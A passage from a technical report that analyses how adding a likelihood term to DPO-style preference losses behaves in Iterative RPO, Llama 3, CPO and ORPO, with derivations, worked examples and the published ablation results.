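Liu and colleagues also tried only preferred responses as the baseline. These meet the theorem's condition because the comparisons cover them, but they are also the responses most likely to carry evidence about the reward, so an improvement over DPO is compatible with either reading. Repeating the runs with the rejected responses as the baseline would be more informative, because a small weight on them should still help if the pessimistic argument is right but hurt if the evidence reading is right.

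## Adding the likelihood of the preferred response from the same pair

Most developers who add a likelihood term have no separate demonstrations. They apply it to the preferred response of each comparison, so that the same pair appears in both parts of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{n}\right],$$

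where $n$ is either 1 or the length of $y_w$ in tokens. Liu and colleagues can defend this as a choice of baseline, since their argument doesn't require the preferred responses to be evidence of anything. The evidence reading has a harder time, because the label that made a response "preferred" is already in the DPO term.

Three widely cited recipes use the likelihood of the preferred response. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Iterative RPO, unrelated to Liu and colleagues' RPO) trains a model on its own solutions to reasoning problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses the likelihood term in the last stage of each round of post-training. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) trains a translation model with CPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy.

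| | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Divided by length | Who wrote the preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative RPO | 0.1 | 1 | Yes | The model being trained, plus some human solutions |
| Llama 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Not specified | Various models from earlier rounds, with some human edits |
| CPO | 0.1 | 1 | No | GPT-4 (39%), the starting model (38%), human translators (23%) |

Similar weights on the likelihood term have very different effects depending on whether the term is divided by response length. At the start of training, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ pushes up the log-probability of a preferred response with a coefficient of 0.05. For a 200-token solution, Iterative RPO's likelihood term adds 0.005, a tenth of that. CPO's adds 1, about twenty times the push from its comparison term. Responses in Llama 3's preference data average 284 tokens, so its likelihood term adds 0.0007 if the developers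 divided by length and 0.2 if they didn't.

These ratios change during training. DPO's coefficient shrinks as the model learns to predict the labels, while the likelihood term's coefficient stays constant. Once the model gives a label 95% probability, DPO's coefficient has fallen to 0.005, the same as that of Iterative RPO's likelihood term for a 200-token solution. A likelihood term that is minor at the start can therefore determine what happens to the preferred responses later.

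### Counting a label twice

To see what a labelled pair says about the reward, write its probability as the probability of drawing the two responses times the probability of the label:

$$P(y_w,y_l,\text{label}\mid x,r)=q(y_w,y_l\mid x)\;\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $q$ describes whatever produced the pair, usually one or two language models. If $q$ does not depend on the reward we are trying to infer, its logarithm is a constant and only the Bradley-Terry term remains. The DPO loss then already contains all the evidence in the pair. Adding $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ uses the label a second time, because the label determined which response is $y_w$. It also treats the sampler as a demonstrator pursuing the reward, so a response looks better if the sampler produces it often.

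Suppose three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, have equal rewards. The sampler rarely produces $c$, so 90% of the pairs are $a$ against $b$, 5% are $a$ against $c$ and 5% are $b$ against $c$. Each response wins half of its comparisons. Then $a$ and $b$ each make up 47.5% of the winners, and $c$ makes up 5%.

With a uniform reference, the comparisons alone give each response a probability of 1/3, which is correct. To find the minimum of the combined loss, write $p$ for the probability of $a$, which equals that of $b$, and $s$ for the probability of $c$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

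$$0.1\,\beta\left(\frac{p^\beta}{p^\beta+s^\beta}-\frac12\right)=\lambda\,(s-0.05),\qquad 2p+s=1.$$

The left side is the comparisons' pull towards equal probabilities, and the right side is the likelihood term's pull towards the winners' frequencies.

| Loss | Probability of $c$ |
|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 0.33 |
| $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda=1/200$ | 0.12 |
| $\beta=1$, $\lambda=1$ | 0.08 |
| $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ | 0.05 |
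| Likelihood only | 0.05 |

With $\beta=1$ and equal weights, the fitted model predicts that $a$ beats $c$ 84% of the time, although they tie in the data. Collecting more pairs would not correct this, since only the proportions enter the equation. The row with a weight of 1/200 corresponds to dividing by a length of 200 tokens, and even there $c$ has about a third of the probability it should have. The last two losses are almost indistinguishable because a small $\beta$ makes the comparisons' influence very weak.

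The error depends on the reference. If both responses are independent draws from the reference policy, equally good responses win in proportion to their reference probabilities. The likelihood term then pulls the policy towards the reference, so it acts as a regularizer and adds no spurious reward. In the example, the reference was uniform but the sampler was not, and the term caused the difference to be counted as reward.

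The likelihood term is not a correct interpretation of the preference label, even when both responses are drawn from the reference policy. As noted earlier, picking the winner of two such draws can at most double a response's frequency. With $\beta=0.1$, a policy that matches the winners' frequencies assigns a response an implicit reward of at most $0.1\log 2\approx0.07$, however much annotators like it. The DPO term fits much larger reward differences to the same labels, and the likelihood term then shrinks them.

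The sampler often depends on the reward, because developers had already trained it to produce good responses. But both responses in the pair are then draws from it, so the joint likelihood would contain $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ as well as $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. No recipe here raises the likelihood of rejected responses. Using only the preferred responses makes sense for a regularizer, but treating the sampler as a demonstrator cannot justify it.

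### Winners that experts wrote

The double-counting argument fails if someone wrote the preferred response while pursuing the reward, before anybody compared it with anything. Suppose an expert writes $y_e$, a model draws $y_m$, and an annotator then compares them. The probability of all this is

$$\pi^*(y_e\mid x)\;q(y_m\mid x)\;P(\text{label}\mid y_e,y_m,x,r).$$

The first and last factors depend on the reward. Their logarithms are a likelihood term and a comparison term, respectively. There is one demonstration for each comparison, so the joint likelihood gives $\lambda=1$ without length normalization. The label adds new evidence because it does not determine who wrote the response.

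But the likelihood term should then include the expert's response even when it loses. If we keep only the expert responses that win, we are again using the preference label to select the demonstrations. A true joint likelihood differs in this way from the usual practice, which applies the likelihood term to the preferred response, whoever wrote it.

For each source sentence, Xu and colleagues had a human translation from the public dataset FLORES-200, a translation by GPT-4 and one by their starting model, ALMA-13B-LoRA. Two automatic scoring models rated all three. The translation with the highest average score became the preferred response, the one with the lowest became the rejected response, and they discarded the third. The human translators worked independently of this ranking, so their translations are legitimate demonstrations. But only about 23% of the preferred responses are human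 translations. For the rest, CPO raises the likelihood of a machine translation.

Xu and colleagues would not want to include all the human translations, because they start from the view that many are flawed. For a Chinese sentence about a Haitian politician, the human translation reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", without saying what CEP is, while both models wrote out the name of the electoral council. For translations into English, the two scoring models rated ALMA's version above the human one 73% and 60% of the time. A shared-reward model could account for careless translators by giving them a higher temperature, but it would still count their losing translations as weak evidence. Dropping those translations and promoting the winning machine translations is a reasonable way to build a good training set, but it is no longer inference from what translators chose to write.

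Some of Llama 3's preference data are closer to ideal demonstrations. After choosing between two responses, annotators could improve the winner by editing it or by telling a model what to change. An edited response reflects the annotator's own idea of a good answer in a way that a choice cannot. It is still a limited demonstration, because the annotator started from a model's text and most of the wording may be the model's. Ranking the edited version above the original also isn't a separate judgement, since the edit was meant to improve the response. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the edited responses as part of the rankings that train its reward model. If they also serve as winners in the DPO stage, treating the likelihood term as demonstration evidence is more justified for them than for the rest of the data.

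### Samples kept only when they are correct

Iterative RPO gives a different reason to treat the likelihood term as demonstration evidence. In each round, the current model writes 30 solutions to every GSM8K training problem, and a program checks whether each final answer matches the known one. Solutions with correct answers become winners and the others become losers, with ten pairs per problem and 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. The model at the start of the round is both the sampler and the reference policy.

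A correct solution looks like an unremarkable draw from a model, but filtering changes its distribution. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference answers correctly. The KL-regularized optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of every incorrect solution goes to zero and that of every correct one goes to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/p$. This limit is the reference policy conditioned on being correct, and we sample from it when we draw solutions from the reference and discard the wrong ones. So even without a demonstrator, the filtered solutions are exact demonstrations from an optimal policy.

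Strictly, they fail the temperature test, since they come from the $\beta=0$ limit while the DPO term uses $\beta=0.1$. The difference is negligible here, because if the reference is right half the time, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ is wrong only 0.005% of the time. Moving to the $\beta=0$ limit also doesn't conflict with the comparisons. The checker never prefers an incorrect answer to a correct one, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, whatever the value of $\beta$.

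For the same reason, counting the check twice does no harm. A policy that copies the reference's correct solutions in their original proportions minimizes both terms, so it also minimizes their sum under any positive weights. Each term also contributes something the other doesn't. The likelihood term keeps the relative probabilities of different correct solutions as they were in the reference, which the comparisons don't determine, and this is appropriate if all correct solutions are equally good.

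The match is close but not perfect. In the first two rounds, the model sampled responses at a temperature of 0.8, which sharpened its token probabilities and made common phrasings more frequent among the winners than under the reference. Through the likelihood term, this excess acts as a small reward for common phrasing. On GSM8K, the winners also include the human-written solution to each problem, so that every problem has a winner. If the model never gets a problem right, the human solution wins all ten pairs and a single demonstration counts ten times, whereas on easy problems it is one of many winners.

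Treating the likelihood term as demonstration evidence is formally correct in this case, but it adds little, because demonstrations are useful as evidence when the reward is unknown, and here a program computes it. The term transfers a known optimal policy into the network's weights. It might also teach the network what correct reasoning looks like on other problems, but that depends on how the network generalizes rather than on any inference about what people value.

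### What the term does for reasoning

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* calls the term crucial for performance and gives empirical evidence for including it. It trains Llama 2 70B Chat on the first round's data with the full loss and with each part alone, then compares the results. The benchmarks include ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

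| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Likelihood of the winners | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| Likelihood of the winners, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| Both terms together | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

Adding the likelihood term to DPO raises accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, far more than sampling error could explain. The 2-point gain on ARC is not much larger than its standard error of about 1.5. On MATH, training on the likelihood of the preferred responses alone gives most of the improvement, while on ARC most of it comes from DPO.

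The fourth row is the most informative about what the term does. In that run, the model was first trained on the winners and then used as the reference for DPO, so the reference policy already had whatever supervised training on the winners could provide. DPO still scored below the supervised model on both mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, the log-probability of the winners fell during DPO, and it fell more steeply after supervised training on them. With the likelihood term in the loss, the log-probability rose, and the final accuracy was 73.1% whether or not training started from the supervised model. The benefit thus seems to come from having the term present during preference training, as we would expect of a regularizer.

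The comparisons, in turn, correct a weakness in the likelihood term. When the model trained only on the preferred responses, the log-probability of incorrect solutions rose almost as much as that of correct ones. This is expected, because a wrong solution often shares its format, vocabulary and first few steps with a right one. Only the comparison term trains the model to favor the differences that make a solution correct.

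Later rounds raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. If each round reached the exact minimum, one round would be enough on the training problems, because conditioning on correctness twice is the same as doing it once. The later gains show how far a real run is from that minimum. Doubling the data in the first round gave only 74.8%, so having more pairs doesn't fully explain these gains.

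The paper's winners and losers both come from the current model, so they all have reasonably high probability to begin with. The paper says it is unclear whether the likelihood term is necessary for sequences from other sources, such as other models. Llama 3 and CPO both use the term with such sequences.

### Llama 3 and what both responses have in common

For each prompt, Llama 3's developers sampled two responses from two different models, which could differ in their training data and alignment recipe. Annotators chose one and rated the strength of their preference on a four-point scale. Only pairs with one of the two strongest ratings entered DPO training. The reference was a newly fine-tuned model, so it differed from the sampler, as in the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$.

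The developers added the term partly to preserve formatting. If both responses in nearly every pair are properly formatted, the labels contain almost no information about formatting, and DPO can damage it. The likelihood term protects formatting because it rewards every feature of the preferred response, including those the rejected response shares.

But the term can reinforce bad shared habits as well as good ones. In early rounds, the developers found too many emojis and exclamation marks in their mostly model-generated training data, and used rules to filter them out. If both responses to a prompt contain emojis, the label gives no evidence about whether emojis are good, but a likelihood term still makes them more probable whenever the winners use more emojis than the reference. This is the same error as in the example, with emojis in place of $a$ and $b$. The term works well for formatting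 because someone has already checked that the sampler's formatting is good.

Another change to the loss makes this protection more important. The developers removed special formatting tokens, including the one that ends a response, from the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both responses, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once, which the developers suspected caused models to repeat themselves or stop abruptly. With the tokens masked, the comparisons no longer directly influence when a response ends, and the likelihood term is the only part of the loss that does, if it still includes them.

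The same judgement can enter a Llama 3 model three times. The newest comparisons help to train a reward model, which picks the best of 10 to 30 samples per prompt for supervised fine-tuning. They then appear in the DPO term and in the likelihood term. This repetition would be a serious error when estimating a reward from independent observations, but it may be harmless or even useful when the goal is a model that reliably writes good answers, provided that validation scores determine the weights of the loss terms.

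*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no results for training without the likelihood term, so the term's use by a large developer shows that it was acceptable in practice but not how much it contributed.

### CPO and the missing reference

CPO's comparison term contains no reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{P}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)+\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big].$$

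Removing the reference saves memory and time, since DPO runs two models on every response. The simplest justification is to assume that the reference is uniform, so its two probabilities cancel. Xu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the loss with a uniform reference is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the DPO loss with an ideal reference. Their ideal reference gives the preferred translation a probability of 1. It must then give the rejected translation a probability of 0, which makes the constant infinite. Once the infinities cancel, the theorem reduces to $-z\leq\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference inside the logistic function. This inequality is true but implies nothing about DPO with an ordinary reference.

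They add the likelihood term as a regularizer. They require the policy to stay within a small KL divergence of the distribution of preferred translations, turn this constraint into a penalty and set its coefficient to 1. They call it a *behaviour cloning* regularizer, after the robotics term for imitating recorded behaviour without inferring the reward behind it.

Despite this derivation, CPO has almost the form that a shared reward implies. With a uniform reference, it is the combined loss with one demonstration per comparison. It does not divide by length, so its effective number of demonstrations equals the number of preferred translations, about 22,000. Unlike Iterative RPO, it passes the count test arithmetically, but the same labels used for the comparisons also selected those translations.

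CPO also resembles the strict variant from earlier in the report, in which annotators choose between two responses by the same rule that demonstrators use to choose among all of them. That variant has no reference ratio and no $\beta$ in its comparison term, so CPO matches it when $\beta=1$. The loss for one pair is then

$$-2\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

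where the factor of 2 makes the double counting visible.

But CPO uses $\beta=0.1$, which is far from the strict rule. If the policy assigns one translation ten times the probability of another, the strict rule predicts that a judge prefers the more probable one 91% of the time, and CPO predicts 56%. Using this value amounts to assuming that translators are ten times as consistent as judges. The opposite is more plausible in Xu and colleagues' data, because the judges are two fixed scoring models that would produce the same scores every time, whereas the translations come from a person and two different language models.

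### What the term does for translation

Xu and colleagues tested the components on ten translation directions between English and five other languages. They scored the results with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, the same models that had selected the preferred translations.

| Training | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET | From English: KIWI-XXL | From English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
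| Likelihood of the winners | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| DPO and likelihood | 82.42 | 89.05 | 84.74 | 93.53 |
| CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

DPO alone made the model slightly worse on every measure, while DPO with the likelihood term made it clearly better. Xu and colleagues estimate that a difference of 1.24 points on either scale agrees with human judgement 80% of the time. Adding the likelihood term to DPO raised scores by more than this in three of the four columns. Removing the reference had a smaller effect, of at most 1.00 points.

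The two directions suggest different explanations. For translation into English, imitating the preferred translations accounts for most of CPO's gain on XCOMET, so they seem to contain useful information about good translation. For translation from English, neither imitation nor DPO helped on its own, but the two together gained about two points on KIWI-XXL, and CPO gained about three. If the preferred translations were valuable mainly as demonstrations, training on them alone should have helped at least a little. A better explanation for this direction is that the comparisons contain the useful information, but DPO can't use it without something to keep the probability of the preferred translations from falling.

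Since the scoring models chose the winners, these gains could partly reflect their biases. Xu and colleagues checked this in several ways, most convincingly with a human evaluation. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 translations from Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16, although 40% of the pairs were ties. However, word overlap with the human translations fell. For translation from English, the score on BLEU, the standard measure of overlap, dropped from 31.9 to 27.0. So CPO did not make the model write more like the human translators, who are the only arguably independent demonstrators in the data.

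### Recipes since then

Later work has not settled whether a general method should include the term. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, sorted the differences between DPO and its variants into seven components, one of which is a likelihood term. Three of the ten existing methods they compared include it: CPO, the earlier SLiC-HF, and odds-ratio preference optimization, the subject of the next section. Their method combines several of the components but omits this one. It raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 51.7%. This strong result on general chat is compatible with the large drops in mathematics performance, because in mathematics one wrong step can spoil an answer and a drift away from correct solutions does more harm.

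*Atla Selene Mini*, a model report from 2025, follows Iterative RPO's form, and its preferred responses consist of a written critique and a verdict. Its developers tried two weights for the likelihood term, both above zero, so they compared amounts of the term but did not test leaving it out. *InPars+* (2025) applies CPO, previously used for translation, to generating search queries for training retrieval systems, and it justifies the uniform reference with the same upper-bound argument.

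Other papers can also omit the term when they describe the method. *LegalDrill* (2026), which concerns legal reasoning in small models, cites Iterative RPO as an example of iterative preference training for reasoning, but gives plain DPO as the loss for every round. In the Iterative RPO experiments on GSM8K, the run with the term reached 73.1%, compared with 61.8% without it.

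## Odds-ratio preference optimization

CPO removes the reference policy from preference training. Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also removes the fine-tuning stage that normally comes first, so a single run turns a pretrained base model into one that answers requests. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) trains on preference comparisons alone. Its loss has one term that raises the likelihood of each preferred response and a smaller term that contrasts that response with the rejected one.

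### Why imitation also makes rejected responses more likely

The method grew out of a pilot experiment. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the open language model OPT-350M on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the preferred ones, and was sometimes higher.

*ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model* attributes the rising probability of rejected responses to the likelihood loss, which has no direct penalty on tokens outside the answer. That is not quite right, because the token probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. A better explanation is that both responses in a pair are turns in the same kind of dialogue, and both became more probable as OPT learned what such dialogue looks like. The likelihood-only run in the Iterative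 RPO experiments showed the same effect with correct and incorrect solutions.

Either way, the model needs the rejected responses to learn what is wrong with them. Hong and colleagues took the idea of a penalty from unlikelihood training, an earlier technique that lowers the probability of tokens a developer wants to avoid, such as repetitions. ORPO penalizes the rejected response instead, so developers don't have to list unwanted tokens.

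### The loss and its gradient

ORPO measures how probable a response is by the geometric mean of its token probabilities,

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the length in tokens. With $\bar p_w$ and $\bar p_l$ for the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{P}}\left[-\log\bar p_w-\lambda_{\text{OR}}\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\bar p_w}{1-\bar p_w}-\log\frac{\bar p_l}{1-\bar p_l}\right)\right].$$

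The weight $\lambda_{\text{OR}}$ multiplies the comparison term, whereas $\lambda$ in the combined loss multiplies the likelihood term. The expression inside the logistic function is the log of the *odds ratio*. If $\bar p_w=0.7$ and $\bar p_l=0.6$, the odds are 2.33 and 1.5, so the log odds ratio is 0.44, while the log of the probability ratio is 0.15.

To find the gradient, differentiate the log-odds of one response:

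$$\nabla\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}=\nabla\log\bar p+\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\nabla\log\bar p=\frac{\nabla\log\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

Writing $z$ for the log odds ratio, the comparison term therefore moves the weights in the direction

$$\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\left(\frac{\nabla\log\bar p_w}{1-\bar p_w}-\frac{\nabla\log\bar p_l}{1-\bar p_l}\right).$$

The first factor shrinks as the model learns to predict the label, as in DPO. The denominators are new. Hong and colleagues say that they amplify the gradient when the probability of a response is low, but the opposite is true. The factor $1/(1-\bar p)$ is 1.1 at $\bar p=0.1$, 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9, so it amplifies the gradient for responses that the model already finds likely. (The paper also prints the expression above as the gradient of the loss, when it is the negative gradient.)

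DPO's loss does not change when both log-probabilities rise or fall by the same amount. ORPO's does, because it gives the larger coefficient to the response with the higher $\bar p$. In the example, the factors are 3.3 for the preferred response and 2.5 for the rejected one, so raising both log-probabilities equally reduces the loss. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, lowering both equally reduces it.

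Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, make a related but stronger claim. They rewrite the comparison term as

$$-\log\bar p_w-\log(1-\bar p_l)+\log\big(\bar p_w(1-\bar p_l)+\bar p_l(1-\bar p_w)\big)$$

and conclude that it already includes the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response, which might make a separate likelihood term redundant. The algebra is correct, but the last part can cancel the first. When both probabilities are small, the sum is close to $-\log\bar p_w+\log(\bar p_w+\bar p_l)$, which depends only on their ratio. The comparison term thus acts partly like a likelihood term for pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and works against one for the rest.

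Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities because they wanted a mild penalty. Suppose $\bar p_w$ stays at 0.7 and training has to raise the logistic function's argument to 2. Then $\bar p_l$ has to fall to 0.24 with odds, but to 0.09 with plain probabilities. They argue that such strong suppression harms a model that is still learning how to respond. In their test on UltraFeedback, the log-probabilities quickly fell below −4 with the probability ratio. With the odds ratio, they fell that far only after the model had started to overfit.

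A larger scale factor on the probability ratio would also make the penalty milder. Zhao and colleagues show that, when the two probabilities are close, ORPO's comparison term is nearly the same as comparing average log-probabilities per token with

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1-\bar p_l}.$$

In the example this gives $2.5\times0.154=0.39$, close to the exact 0.44. But $\beta$ then varies from pair to pair, and is 1.4 when $\bar p_l=0.3$ and 10 when $\bar p_l=0.9$. If we read the term as a model of annotators, it implies that they discriminate more sharply between texts that this particular network predicts well, which is hard to justify.

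### Two terms that imply different rewards

Leaving out the reference policy amounts to assuming a uniform one. At a temperature of 1, the likelihood term then implies a reward of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Dividing the term by length only gives long demonstrations less weight. The implied reward still applies to the whole response, not to each token, because the policy is still a distribution over whole responses. The comparison term is a Bradley-Terry loss with a different reward, $\log\big(\bar p/(1-\bar p)\big)$.

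The two rewards can even rank responses differently:

| Response | Length | $\bar p$ | Reward from the likelihood term | Reward from the comparison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 tokens | 0.6 | −51 | 0.41 |
| B | 200 tokens | 0.7 | −71 | 0.85 |

The likelihood term implies that A is better by 20, while the comparison term implies that B is better by 0.44. No temperature or prompt constant can make these differences match, so ORPO fails the reward test. If both responses had 200 tokens, both terms would imply that B is better, but by 31 for the likelihood term and 0.44 for the comparison term.

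The mismatch comes from length normalization. If a model writes ten-token responses and chooses each token from two equally likely options, there are 1,024 possible responses, each with $\bar p=0.5$, so the values of $\bar p$ add up to 512 instead of 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise note that a normalized probability is no longer a strict probability measure. This undermines the usual explanation of the odds, given by Hong and colleagues, that odds of $k$ mean the model is $k$ times more likely to generate the response than not. Response B has odds of 2.3, but the model's actual chance of generating it is about $10^{-31}$.

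### Treating each response as valid or invalid

The comparison term does have a consistent probabilistic meaning, although a different one. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, translate preference losses into logical formulas. They treat "this response is a valid output" as a separate yes-or-no event for each response, with the model's score as its probability. ORPO's comparison term is then the negative log-probability that the preferred response is valid and the rejected one is not, given that exactly one of them is valid:

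$$\frac{\bar p_w(1-\bar p_l)}{\bar p_w(1-\bar p_l)+\bar p_l(1-\bar p_w)}=\sigma(z).$$

Richardson and colleagues leave the likelihood term out of their analysis and describe such terms as regularizers, but their reading easily extends to it. If we treat a demonstration as the observation that a response is valid, the negative log-probability of that observation is $-\log\bar p_w$, which is ORPO's likelihood term. The likelihood and odds-ratio terms then imply the same reward, the log-odds that a response is valid.

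The validity reading satisfies the reward test by changing what a demonstration means. It treats a demonstration as an absolute verdict on one response, much like the maximum score that UFT gives to demonstrations, rather than as a choice from everything the demonstrator could have written. It also has the same difficulty as UFT, because a language model cannot assign these verdicts freely. If all 1,024 responses in the example are excellent and the model generates them equally often, it still gives each only a 50% chance of being valid. The more good answers a prompt has, the lower each one must score. The validity reading therefore explains the form of the loss, but it does not make a language model's probabilities a sensible measure of quality.

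### What a joint likelihood would require

Using whole-response probabilities in both terms would remove the mismatch. Even a short response usually has a tiny probability, so $1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is practically 1 and the odds are practically equal to the probability. The comparison term then matches the strict variant's, in which annotators choose between two responses by the same rule that demonstrators use to choose among all responses. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) presents ORPO's odds ratio as a plain ratio of probabilities, which fits this hypothetical version better than the published one.

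Without length normalization, the loss would depend strongly on response length. *REFA* (2024) points out that a model could then raise a response's probability by making it shorter. Length would also distort the comparison term. At an average token probability of 0.65, an extra 100 tokens lower the log-probability by 43. If the preferred response is shorter by that much, the comparison loss starts near zero and the model learns almost nothing from the label. If it is longer by that much, the loss starts at about 43, and the gradient with respect to the log-probability difference stays near its maximum until the model has made up most of the gap.

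*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) has the same problem. It adds a penalty to DPO that keeps the total probability of the compared responses from drifting. Whole-response probabilities are too small for a stable penalty, so it also normalizes them by length. The normalized values are no longer probabilities, though the penalty may still stabilize training.

A reference policy would solve most of the length problem, because only departures from the reference would count as reward. The base model could serve as the reference, so ORPO would still not need a separate fine-tuning stage. But it would lose some of its computational advantage. Hong and colleagues count four forward passes per batch for DPO and two for ORPO, which also keeps only one model in memory. Developers could reduce the added overhead by computing the reference probabilities once and storing them.

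ORPO also counts each preference label twice, as CPO does. To avoid this, it would need separately collected demonstrations, whose number would set the weight. With all of these changes, ORPO would become Direct AIHF and would no longer use odds or reduce the amount of data to collect.

### A likelihood term that dominates the loss

Hong and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{OR}}$ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.25 for the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. Written in the form of the combined loss, these are likelihood weights of 10, 5 and 4. Both terms use per-token averages, so we can compare their influence directly. When $\bar p_w=\bar p_l=0.5$, the likelihood term raises $\log\bar p_w$ with a coefficient of 1 and the comparison term with a coefficient of $\lambda_{\text{OR}}$, so the likelihood term's effect is four to ten times as strong. In most other recipes with length normalization,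 the comparison term dominates at the start.

The large weight makes sense because the likelihood term replaces supervised fine-tuning. A base model has not yet been trained to hold a conversation, and many of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback come from stronger chat models. Raising the likelihood of these responses trains the base model to imitate those models, which would be useful even if the preference labels contained little information about the reward.

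In one experiment, Mistral was trained with different weights, $\lambda_{\text{OR}}$, on the odds-ratio term. At $\lambda_{\text{OR}}=0.1$, the preferred responses became more likely, but the rejected responses did not become less likely. At 0.5, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. At 1, both became less likely while the gap between them widened, which is the same problem that likelihood terms are meant to prevent in DPO. Neither term in the loss directly lowers the preferred response's probability once the model ranks it first, so the drop must come from parameters that the two responses share.

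The weight also affected what the model was good at. On MT-Bench, the model trained with a weight of 1 did worse than the one trained with 0.1 at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better at role play, the humanities, and science and technology. Here too, keeping the probability of correct answers high matters most where few answers are correct. This supports using the likelihood term as a regularizer as well as for imitation. It provides little support for or against treating the term as demonstration evidence, because no run varied the source of the responses.

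### The original results

Hong and colleagues' main results are AlpacaEval win rates that are not corrected for length. AlpacaEval 1.0 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model instead of GPT-4.

| Base model | Training | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Supervised fine-tuning | 48.37% | 0.11% |
| Phi-2 | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 50.63% | 0.78% |
| Phi-2 | ORPO | 71.80% | 6.35% |
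| Llama 2 7B | Meta's chat version | 71.34% | 4.96% |
| Llama 2 7B | ORPO | 81.26% | 9.44% |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr-beta | 90.60% | 10.99% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | 87.92% | 11.33% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO, cleaned data | 91.41% | 12.20% |

The Phi-2 comparison is less decisive than it looks because its baselines are very weak. A win rate of 0.11% suggests that fine-tuning barely worked. The Llama 2 baselines were even worse, since fine-tuning, with or without DPO, produced outputs that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate. They take this as support for ORPO, but it more likely reflects a problem in the baseline training, because fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on good answers normally produces at least readable text.

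The amount of training also differed. Supervised fine-tuning ran for one epoch and DPO for three, while ORPO ran for up to ten, and Hong and colleagues chose the ORPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Because the likelihood term dominates ORPO's loss, the relevant control is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses for just as long. Without that control, we cannot tell how much of Phi-2's gain comes from the comparisons and how much from extra imitation.

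The Mistral result is more informative because its baseline, Zephyr-beta, is competent. Zephyr-beta was fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, while ORPO used only UltraFeedback, for one epoch. ORPO's 1.2-point lead on version 2.0 is not much larger than the standard error of either score, and it required a cleaned dataset. On the original data, ORPO was slightly ahead on version 2.0 and behind on version 1.0. It is fair to conclude that ORPO matched a two-stage pipeline with less data and computation, but not that it produced a better model.

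Results on smaller models were mixed. Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with other methods on two datasets, using OPT models of three sizes and a reward model as the judge. ORPO beat supervised fine-tuning in 69% to 84% of comparisons. Against DPO, it won 42% to 51% with the two smaller models, and 58% and 71% with the largest (1.3 billion parameters).

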